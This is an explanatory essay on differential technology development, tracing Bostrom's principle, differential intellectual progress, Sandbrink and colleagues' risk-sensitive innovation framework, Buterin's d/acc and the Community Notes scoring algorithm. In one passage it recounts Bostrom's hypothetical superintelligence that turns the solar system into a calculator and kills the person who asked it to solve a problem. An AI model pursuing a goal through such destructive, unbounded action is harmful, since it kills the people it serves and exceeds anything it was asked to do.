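# Differential technology development after 2022: Sandbrink and colleagues' framework and Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

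## What was the differential idea, and where did wisdom come into it?

Differential technological development is the proposal that the people who fund, regulate and carry out research should influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put it forward in 2002, in a paper on existential risks, his term for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its potential. About a decade later, other writers extended it from technologies to insights of every kind and called this differential intellectual progress. Jonas Sandbrink and four coauthors developed a newer version in 2022 as a framework for innovation policy, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out another in 2023, a programme he called d/acc.

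### Bostrom's argument

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that if a technology is feasible and would make a great deal of money, probably nobody can prevent its development. He limits this claim to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Governments can tolerate some violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little illicit production does a little damage. But an imperfect ban is not enough for a bacterium-sized robot that copies itself out of ordinary organic matter, since a single release could kill everyone. Bostrom is concerned with technologies of this second kind.

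Bostrom writes that people can affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which technologies appear, though how far "we" can do this depends on who "we" are. He therefore recommends that people "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

The paper's leading example is molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Bostrom expected a destructive replicator to be considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against it, so the world would be vulnerable between the two inventions. He wanted policy to shorten that period or, better, to get the defence working before many independent powers had the weapon. In biology, he wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological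 weapons as much as possible.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom describes how states should enforce such a delay. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, that plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and that other laboratories are close behind. He argues that states should then limit the uses of assemblers and monitor compliance until countermeasures are ready. If a country refuses to join and persuasion fails, he supports using force.

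By the same reasoning, Bostrom wanted superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, to come early and before nanotechnology, which now looks odd. He argued that humanity would have to face the danger of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could speed up defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts the claim about defences, since a superintelligence might help attackers more. He also suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle, and wonders how far such judgements follow whichever danger people are discussing at the time. This is a weakness in Bostrom's rule, which orders technologies only after someone has judged which are protective and which are dangerous, and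 gives no way to make that judgement.

Nielsen also finds the passage on bans too dismissive. A lock on a front door is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly that nobody develops them, which suggests that an invention's commercial potential can change. In *Differential Technology Development*, Bostrom's former colleague Anders Sandberg went through a long list of historical bans. None was completely effective, but he found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held, as have the bans on cloning humans, for which there is hardly any demand. Bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can develop it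 cheaply and out of sight. The US government could not hold back strong encryption in the 1990s because computer code crosses borders too easily.

That record supports Bostrom's argument about the technologies he feared most, and Nielsen's objection weakens that argument less than it seems to. A ban that some people evade still delays a technology, and Bostrom's aim was to change when technologies arrive.

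### If everything gets invented anyway

The pessimism about bans reflects a more general idea, which Bostrom later made explicit as the technology completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) hypothesizes that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

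The conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or an attainable one might never be developed even though research continued elsewhere. Bostrom's argument against the second possibility is, in effect, that even an unfunded line of work benefits from better instruments and theory in neighbouring fields, until a step that once required a large programme takes only a tiny effort.

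If the conjecture holds, a campaign to keep an important capability out of the world for good will fail unless it stops science altogether, and funding one line of research over another changes only when capabilities arrive. But the timing may matter a great deal. Bostrom points out that having a capability does not settle how people will use it, or whether they will use it at all. The results may depend on the order in which capabilities arrive, the laws and customs in force at the time, individual choices and luck. The conjecture therefore shifts the focus of policy from permanent bans to influencing when and in what order capabilities arrive.

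Sandberg writes that there was no technical reason for long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and that if vaccines had come first, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics. This slightly oversimplifies, because someone would still have had to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic and want to give it to the people living there. Developing technologies in a good order creates an opportunity, but the people who hold the technology decide how to use it.

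The unilateralist's curse also gives him a reason to expect completion that does not rest on profit. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, each additional actor raises the chance that someone takes it by mistake. Suppose each of 20 laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so slowing a danger requires near-unanimity. The same arithmetic helps protective projects, which need only one willing funder. If each of 20 funders independently has a one-in-five chance of seeing the merit of a new safeguard, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 99 percent.

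Bostrom restated the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The new wording refers to the "development" of technologies rather than their "implementation". It also singles out technologies that raise existential risk, and it adds natural dangers to those that good technology should reduce. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reproduces this wording in a map of the book's arguments. On Betz's map, the principle combines with the thesis that superintelligence threatens human survival to give a reason for developing superintelligence more slowly, which reverses the principle's role in 2002. The map also shows the principle giving reasons both for and against cognitive enhancement, since smarter people might reach superintelligence sooner but might also be better able to control it.

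In 2019 Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, kept that wording and applied it to disasters short of extinction as well. He added that timing also matters because the date of an invention determines what kind of society receives it. If civilization is gradually becoming better at handling dangerous discoveries, delaying them helps even when no protective device is on the way. He conceded that where attack keeps the advantage even at technological maturity, or where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, a better order of development gains time but does not solve the problem.

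### From devices to understanding

A society that handles dangerous discoveries better is, roughly, a wiser one. Bostrom included this kind of progress from the start, but only as a peripheral part of the differential idea. In 2002 he named peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper as worthy goals, and classed them as developments "outside technology".

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's principle from technology to intellectual progress more broadly. Their chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" considers the possibility that AI could advance very rapidly to superintelligence. In a passage quoted in a Convergence Analysis post comparing the various "differential" concepts, they endorse the principle but find it insufficient. They argue that a good outcome also depends on solving certain problems in decision theory (the study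 of how a rational agent should choose) and value theory (the study of what is worth wanting) before anyone creates the first superintelligent AI. They therefore recommend differential intellectual progress, which consists in "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AI arrives before any other kind. Differential technological development is a special case of differential intellectual progress.

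An example from Bostrom's 2002 paper helps explain why philosophy is on that list. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine has not malfunctioned, but its builders did not understand what they were asking for, and developing shields or sensors earlier would not have helped them understand it.

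Brian Tomasik, whose chief concern is reducing suffering, took the idea well beyond AI laboratories in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He repeats Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition but says he would replace "risk" with "suffering". He tentatively thinks that faster technology in general may do more harm than good, with plenty of exceptions, and that social science is probably worth advancing. He wants more people thinking about which futures are desirable and which are avoidable, a broader education in the humanities, a cosmopolitan outlook that considers the interests of people unlike oneself, and institutions that make cooperation easier. He also passes on, with some doubts, researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion to improve public decisions through forecasting tournaments and prediction markets.

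The reason for wanting all this before new machines is that new power is safer with people who understand it. Tomasik quotes Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom", and he offers a thought experiment in which people in the Middle Ages race to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly along the way, but they would have missed the centuries of further learning that the actual world had, and they would have made their decisions with poorer philosophy, worse politics and worse social norms. Tomasik grants that growth makes societies more thoughtful, but he asks whether a society that reaches a given level of power slowly is wiser when it gets there than one that reaches it fast. Cooperation is part of the same argument, because a team in an arms race has to build whatever wins, even if that is far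 from what the team would have wanted.

His evidence is thin. He asserts that history has improved almost without interruption in these respects, and he offers analogies, such as that slow-growing crystals have fewer defects. He admits that conditions might instead deteriorate while the world waits, for instance through another cold war. He also acknowledges that wisdom is hard to advance by itself. Education improves judgement but also speeds up technology, and better forecasting might help armies. If only the careful people slow down, they lose their influence over the result. For AI in particular, he guessed that direct work on its philosophical and strategic problems does more good per dollar than a general effort to make people reflective.

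A pair of cases shows where the two ideas part. Take first a vaccine platform that lets a manufacturer go from a new virus to a finished vaccine in far less time. It is a technology, it protects against both natural outbreaks and engineered ones, and Bostrom's 2002 list has vaccines at the head of it. It is also risk-reducing intellectual progress, so it counts under both ideas. Now take a better understanding of what goals an AI should have. There is no device here and nothing to deploy. The insight lowers risk only by changing what the builders of an AI try to build, and it counts clearly only as differential intellectual progress. (A training method that makes an AI reliably pursue whatever goal its builders choose would again count under both.)

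The hedge "clearly" is necessary because Bostrom has not always used "technology" in the same sense. In 2009 he included language and double-entry bookkeeping, and in 2019 he included institutional designs and ideologies. In a sense that broad, a theory of good goals is also a technology, and the two ideas are nearly the same. But Bostrom's examples of what to speed up and slow down are mostly devices, drugs and weapons, and Convergence Analysis reads him and most later users of the term in the narrow sense.

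People who adopt the differential idea can keep some parts of it and drop others. They can keep only the ordering of technologies, as a plan to get protective inventions out early. Slowing dangerous technologies is the easiest part to drop because, as Sandberg observes, threats to a research field's funding meet strong resistance, while new money generates excitement. Without that part, however, protective inventions have to be ready before dangerous technologies that nobody is slowing. The priority given to understanding is also easy to lose, because a funder can order a sensor or a vaccine by a certain date but cannot order good judgement that way. Somebody still needs that judgement to decide which inventions are protective.

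## How does Sandbrink and colleagues' framework work?

Sandbrink and his coauthors wrote for people whose work already includes judging what an invention will do. Responsible innovation is a school of research and policy that tries to build foresight, public values and accountability into innovation. According to *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, a comparison of engineering disciplines, research should serve society's needs and respect public values, and researchers should anticipate its consequences, reflect on them and respond to what they learn. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends such practices to civilian AI developers, who might otherwise overlook risks outside their field. For example, an open-source release could change how countries compete in military AI.

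In the working paper *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue that these efforts have mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. A regulator can make a coal-fired power station cleaner without considering how cheap solar panels would reduce the need for it. Governments that promoted low-emission energy did consider this, and Sandbrink and colleagues want to use climate policy as a model for addressing other risks, by "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing".

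In his doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), Sandbrink argues that oversight of individual virology projects works for the most dangerous experiments but misses the risk that builds up across many ordinary projects, each of which makes viruses a little easier to engineer.

### Four kinds of technology

The framework sorts technologies by their effect on a risk. The authors' 2022 announcement of the paper defines four categories. A risk-increasing technology either harms society insidiously, like fossil fuels, or makes a catastrophe possible, like a method for making viruses more transmissible. A safety technology lowers the risk by modifying the risky technology, for example by capturing carbon from a power station's exhaust. A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and protects people from it, as a vaccine protects them from an engineered virus. A substitute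 technology provides a similar benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels.

The line between safety and defensive technologies is blurry. Sandberg, a coauthor who based his own chapter partly on the paper, counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they don't change the basic car. Someone who regards a seat belt as part of the car would call it a safety technology.

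The distinction between safety and defensive technologies is still useful in practice, because a safety technology works only if the people who run the risky technology cooperate. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A defensive technology doesn't need this cooperation; for example, a city can install sensors for airborne pathogens regardless of what a distant laboratory does.

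Timing also matters within each category. Sandberg writes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late, because the rest of the design is already fixed. The first technology in a field also tends to attract investment, set technical standards and shape the regulations that later ones must meet. A clean substitute that arrives second therefore has to overcome these advantages and match the older product's price.

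### Foreseeing what a technology will do

To use the framework, people must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the version of their paper published in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

Sandberg gives some embarrassing examples of failed foresight. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

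Sandberg thinks that people can foresee a technology's effects more easily in three situations. The first is when the danger follows from the technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell long before the first atomic bomb that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. The second is when a technology improves in small steps, so people can infer what is coming from its present uses. For example, the steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. The third is when a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, so people can observe the damage and respond, as car makers did with crashes.

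Waiting for such evidence can make a technology's risks harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology's course more easily early on, but they often don't learn about its risks until the course is hard to change.

Sandbrink and colleagues partly answer the dilemma in their 2022 paper, where they find that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar panels, for example, reduce emissions even though they became cheap only after fossil fuels had powered industry for well over a century. The dilemma is about controlling a single technology, and a government that has lost control of one may still be able to speed up the development of its rival.

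Late action is probably harder, though. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become safe at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale of its use and *t* is time. The rate never rises as *l* grows, which represents the idea that harms are harder to fix at large scale. Slower growth then lets people learn more about the technology before they depend on it, and gives them longer to develop remedies while remedies are still relatively easy. The assumption about λ is plausible, but the model does not demonstrate it.

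### Changing when it arrives

The usual examples of deliberate acceleration are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Sandberg estimates that each brought its goal forward by at least a decade, but he considers both poor guides to ordinary policy because they arose from international rivalry and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Solar power is a more useful example. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent each time the cumulative volume shipped has doubled. If this pattern held exactly, a module would cost 80 percent of its starting price after one doubling and about 33 percent (0.8⁵) after five, when the cumulative volume would be 32 times the original. Because the price depends on volume and not directly on the date, a government can make modules cheap sooner by paying for them while they are still expensive.

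The calculation probably overstates what a buyer can achieve. Sandberg's reasons for such curves include factory practice, standardization and better design, but also survivorship bias, since analysts tend to study technologies that succeeded. A protective technology that a buyer chooses to support today may not follow the same path.

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also favours acceleration, but only if funders judge independently. Suppose each of ten funders has a 20 percent chance of backing a project, whether protective or harmful. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If all ten followed the advice of one expert, it would be 20 percent. Sandberg therefore values diversity among evaluators, though he acknowledges that one willing funder may not provide enough money.

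Delay is harder, especially where a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand. Sandberg adds that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers work in the open and need grants, while criminals are already breaking the law. A ban can therefore hold back the most careful people more than anyone else. Drug prohibition, for example, drastically reduced scientific study of the banned substances, but illegal producers kept inventing new compounds and better ways to make them.

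Sandbrink and colleagues also write, in a passage of their paper quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, that slowing a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless one actor, or a few who coordinate, leads its development. They suggest that international organizations may have the greatest leverage over technologies that affect global power. The Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for the most advanced chip-making machines, is an example of where such leverage exists. Nielsen notes that the United States pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China from 2018, and he guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. A delay that long is useful only if someone develops protection in the meantime.

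Even a protective technology that arrives in time may fail to solve the problem. Sandberg borrows three conditions for a successful technical fix from the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and researchers should be improving a standard technical core that already exists.

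His example of encryption that can withstand quantum computers fits these conditions well. A fully developed quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption. The new ciphers block that particular attack, specialists can test them against known methods of codebreaking, and software makers can replace the old ciphers with them. Human enhancement fits the conditions poorly by comparison, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement.

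### Who should do what

Sandbrink and colleagues address governments, which pay for research and regulate technology, along with philanthropic funders and companies that have social responsibility policies. In his thesis, Sandbrink works out one version for research funders. They would give virology proposals a graded score for dual-use risk, the risk that someone could use the results to cause harm. The score would break ties between projects close to the funding line. This would give researchers a reason to propose safer work from the start, much as a carbon price encourages companies to plan for lower emissions. The score would not rule out any outstanding project, however dangerous, so funders would still need separate rules for the worst cases.

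Public money helps most where customers do not demand safety themselves. Nielsen points out that the aviation industry learned quickly from the crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, because the danger to passengers was immediate and obvious. Markets are much worse at reducing risks that are delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. The risk of a pandemic starting in a laboratory has all three properties.

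Sandbrink applied the framework to that danger in the Hear This Idea interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*. He wants the world to delay developing the ability to create pandemics until it can robustly contain them. He gives most weight to measures that help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, such as early detection and good protective equipment.

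A customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus from a company that sells made-to-order DNA, so Sandberg wants these companies to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. In the same interview, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that screening should also catch hazards that are not yet public, and that it needs cryptography to avoid revealing which sequences it checks for.

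### Can anyone sort the technologies?

The framework depends on telling protective technologies from dangerous ones, and many people doubt that anyone can. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes an early version of this objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that only a halt to all technological progress would hold back the harmful parts. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years. That falls short of a permanent ban, but it could be enough time to finish a vaccine.

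Nielsen's objection is harder to answer, because he doubts that people can agree on the categories at all. He offers five examples:

- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens enormous destruction, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking.
- A missile shield protects a country, but it may also make that country readier to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or give companies and governments a way to influence their thoughts.
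- An aggressor could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.
- Geoengineering could limit global warming, but it might disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Nielsen has often heard thoughtful people call such a case obvious and then give opposite answers.

The framework can handle some of these cases because its categories are relative to a particular risk. Geoengineering may be protective for warming and risk-increasing for monsoon failure, so it can be listed under both categories without contradiction. The framework has no method for deciding which risk matters more. Sandbrink and colleagues concede this in their December 2023 revision, where they say that the approach generates options which "can then undergo more holistic consideration".

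Relative categories do not help with the missile shield, because it could raise or lower a single risk, nuclear war, depending on how the other side reacts. The limits Sandberg describes apply here. He expects the approach to work badly when a technology has important indirect effects, and to fail when one party's gain is, or appears to be, another's loss.

Sandberg does not claim he can classify everything. He argues that unreliable judgement is still somewhat useful, since it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on the whole and that a new long-lasting poison is bad. He also thinks that people who disagree about whether a technology is good or bad often agree about what would make it safer. Nielsen accepts that some current technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are clear cases. He worries about long-run effects, which the differential idea was meant to address.

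Artificial intelligence is a difficult case for the framework, though Sandbrink and colleagues name it as one of the fields where their approach may help. Sandberg warns that the approach suits general-purpose technologies badly because their effects are hard to predict, and AI is one of these technologies. He still thinks it is clear that methods for making powerful AI safe should come before powerful AI. But Nielsen, among others, has argued that some work on AI safety has plausibly hastened the arrival of superintelligence. If he is right, a funder could choose a project for its protective aim and still bring dangerous AI sooner.

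Biology has the same problem. Sandbrink warns that researchers working on vaccines and gene therapy now engineer viruses, and that some of their methods would also work on viruses that cause pandemics. A vaccine may be defensive while the technique used to develop it increases risk, so a funder has to examine both.

In some cases, rough estimates are more useful than labels such as "protective". Some scientists search for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic, so that the world can prepare. Esvelt argues that this does much more harm than good. He assumes that nature holds many such viruses, and that any one of them has about a 1 in 100 chance of jumping to humans this century. Identifying one would therefore prevent at most 0.01 pandemics per century. To persuade others to act, the scientists would have to publish its genome, and tens of thousands of people have the skill to build a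 virus from synthetic DNA. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody deliberately releases it, we should expect about one release over a century, which is 100 times the number of pandemics prevented.

Both probabilities are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. On Esvelt's other assumptions, the harm would exceed the benefit unless the yearly chance of release were below 1 in 10,000. A written estimate also lets critics see which number to dispute, and it is easy to revise. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with varied backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

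### A more cautious name and a familiar circle

Sandbrink and colleagues made more modest claims as they revised the paper. In 2022 they called differential technology development a "responsible innovation principle". In the December 2023 revision they called it an "innovation governance consideration" that "involves considering opportunities" to change the timing of innovations. They added that it was "one lens" and no substitute for broader responsible innovation governance. They also removed from the abstract the point that the approach can help late in a harmful technology's spread, and changed "potential catastrophic risks" to "potential risks".

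In July 2024, the journal version renamed the approach "risk-sensitive innovation". It kept the three safer categories and the two conditions for use, and its keywords still include Bostrom's original term, "differential technological development". The retreat was only partial, since the 2024 abstract omits the sentence about "one lens" and states more directly that the approach can address risks from synthetic biology and AI. The older name also remains in use in the course *Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics*, which assigns the paper under its 2023 title and has students apply it to AI and biotechnology.

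Sandbrink and colleagues published in *Science and Public Policy*, where they reached readers who may never have heard of Bostrom, but they belonged to his circle. They developed the paper largely at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and colleagues there and at the Centre for the Governance of AI commented on drafts. In the interview, Sandbrink said the idea had been "floating around the Effective Altruism community for a while", referring to a movement that tries to do good by the most effective means. According to the announcement, the concept had been widely discussed, but only within a limited community. The paper therefore brought the idea to new readers, but it is weak evidence that people outside the circle had independently found it convincing.

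The new audience also influenced the paper's scope. According to the announcement, the authors considered calling the idea "differential progress", which could have covered advances in understanding as well as in technology. They kept to technology because it fitted best with the literature on responsible innovation, but they saw merit in defining technology to include "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles", or in extending the concept beyond technology.

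On that wider definition, a better way for funders to estimate risk would also be something to develop early. Of the four categories, it could be classed as a defensive technology, since it lowers the risk from an invention without changing the invention itself. A better understanding of which futures are worth wanting fits less easily, because the framework starts from a specific risk that somebody has already decided to reduce.

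## What does d/acc ask people to build, and why?

Vitalik Buterin asks which technologies make it easier for a free society to survive, a broader concern than any single risk. He proposed d/acc as his answer in November 2023, during a public dispute over whether technology was moving too fast or too slowly.

### A reply to the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had stirred up that quarrel six weeks earlier with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that markets and technology form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He endorses accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development, and complains of a sixty-year campaign against technology under names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics". The first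 of his listed "patron saints" is Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous champion of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general, including in AI.

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agrees with much of this. He thinks even a decade of delay in technological progress is extremely harmful. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy, where the gains from a century of better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh the visible drops from the world wars and the Spanish flu. He considers American drug regulators far too cautious, and he is uneasy about slowing even one industry because industries depend on one another.

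Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what steers progress. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. He thinks new technology often does fix the problems caused by older technology, but only when people set out to make that happen, and pursuing profit won't lead them in the right direction.

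Buterin is also wary of e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology. That enthusiasm makes sense, he writes, only if the strongest power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He has the same complaint about many plans to save the world, which would give a small group enormous power in the hope that they use it well. He therefore wants protection that does not depend on a central authority.

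### Why defence?

Buterin's first argument for defence is geographical. He thinks Switzerland has been able to give great power to its cantons and settle major questions by referendum partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He also credits mountains with protecting Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, many peoples long lived beyond the reach of any state. He contrasts both places with the open Eurasian steppe. His argument is that defensive technology could perhaps protect free government where terrain doesn't.

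These are a few hand-picked cases, and Buterin doesn't look for counterexamples, such as tyrannies in mountainous regions. Elsewhere in the essay he concedes that when a central ruler is far away, local strongmen may steal and oppress. Medieval castles, for example, were excellent defensive technology for the lords who owned them. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) says he has in mind the defence of Switzerland or Zomia, not that of feudal lords and their castles. He therefore wants defence to be easy and the people it protects to control it, which is why the "d" stands for "decentralized" and "democratic" as well as "defensive".

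His second argument comes from a funding experiment at Gitcoin, a platform that pays for projects around Ethereum. Gitcoin matched donations using quadratic funding, which favours projects with many small donors. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed letting donors also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are bad at deciding whom to penalize, so they tend to leave such decisions to a small central board.

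Defensive technology can make some of those decisions unnecessary. Officials have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and secure computers give police less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers. This argument seems stronger than the one about mountains, because it doesn't require a theory of why Switzerland is free. But the protection has to work well, since a vaccine that only half works could leave a government as keen on mandates as before.

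### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the physical and the digital, and divides each again. For large-scale physical defense, he thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure compared with missile shields, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example of such infrastructure is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. Starlink makes a country harder to cut off but leaves one company in control of the connection, so it meets the defensive half of his test but not the decentralized half.

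On the small physical scale, which is mostly biology, one of Buterin's examples is far-UVC, ultraviolet light that may be able to disable airborne germs in occupied rooms. He compares such work to the water engineering that defeated cholera in the nineteenth century. Clean air protects against both natural and engineered germs, even before anyone identifies them. He hopes people everywhere will one day be able to give themselves an open-source vaccine by nasal spray within a month of a pandemic's start.

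Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs for cyber defence. These are a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the holder of a digital passport could prove to a website that she is a unique citizen of her country without showing which citizen she is. The website could then stop one person from opening many accounts.

Buterin distinguishes cyber defence from info defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. A hacker who empties a wallet is clearly attacking its owner, so tools that prevent this are cyber defence. People agree less easily about a misleading post, and he calls tools that help in such cases "info defence". Scams fall somewhere in between, and he wants digital wallets to warn users about them by default.

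Some of this work had funding before d/acc had a name. In 2021 a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu paid for a fund called Balvi, which requires its projects to be open source. By late 2023 it had supported far-UVC research, air-quality monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which scans public data for early signs of epidemics. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, later created a programme based on d/acc, called def/acc. Start-ups have to find customers, so they are a better test of whether defensive technology can pay for itself than a charitable fund is.

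The movement held its first major event in November 2024, a one-day summit at Ethereum's developer conference that ended with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Two months later Buterin listed the year's gains, including progress on open-source vaccines, wider appreciation of clean indoor air and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems. These gains show activity but not yet fewer infections or thefts, and some of the work would surely have happened without d/acc. Researchers have measured the effects of Community Notes, which is also on his list, much more closely, but Twitter launched it in January 2021, before d/acc began.

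### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections or context to posts. Contributors rate each other's notes, and a published algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. In an early version, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be favourable, so a large or well-organized faction could get its own notes shown.

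Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", and the model predicts each one as follows:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model infers the sides from which raters have agreed with each other in the past. The note's score is *i*ₙ, the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. In the 2022 version, X showed users a note if it scored at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if it scored −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings.

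In an invented example, two notes have 20 ratings each. For every rater, μ and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.3, and the viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Share favourable | Score *i*ₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 10 favourable | 9 of 10 favourable | 90% | 0.6 | shown |
| Note B | 18 of 18 favourable | 0 of 2 favourable | 90% | 0.2 | needs more ratings |

Both notes would have passed the old 84 percent rule. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain the score as roughly an average of the ratings after the model has removed leniency and viewpoint. Viewpoint explains none of Note A's ratings, so its score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. For Note B the best fit is a viewpoint of 0.5, so each favourable rating leaves 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 and each unfavourable one leaves 0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. The real algorithm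 also applies a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, but it would change neither result here. The penalty is five times heavier on the scores than on the viewpoints, so the model attributes ratings to a note's general helpfulness only after viewpoint has explained as much as it can.

### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw a misleading post with a highly scored note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by the new method reduced agreement by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the 84 percent rule.

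The evidence on whether notes stop misleading posts from spreading is less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses by the same team, one finding that notes cut the spread by 61 percent on average and the other finding no effect on engagement. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which reposts fell by 46 percent once a note was attached. That figure covers only reposts after the note appears, so if half of a post's reposts would have come before then, the total falls by 23 percent. Goyal and colleagues say notes often arrive after a post has gone viral.

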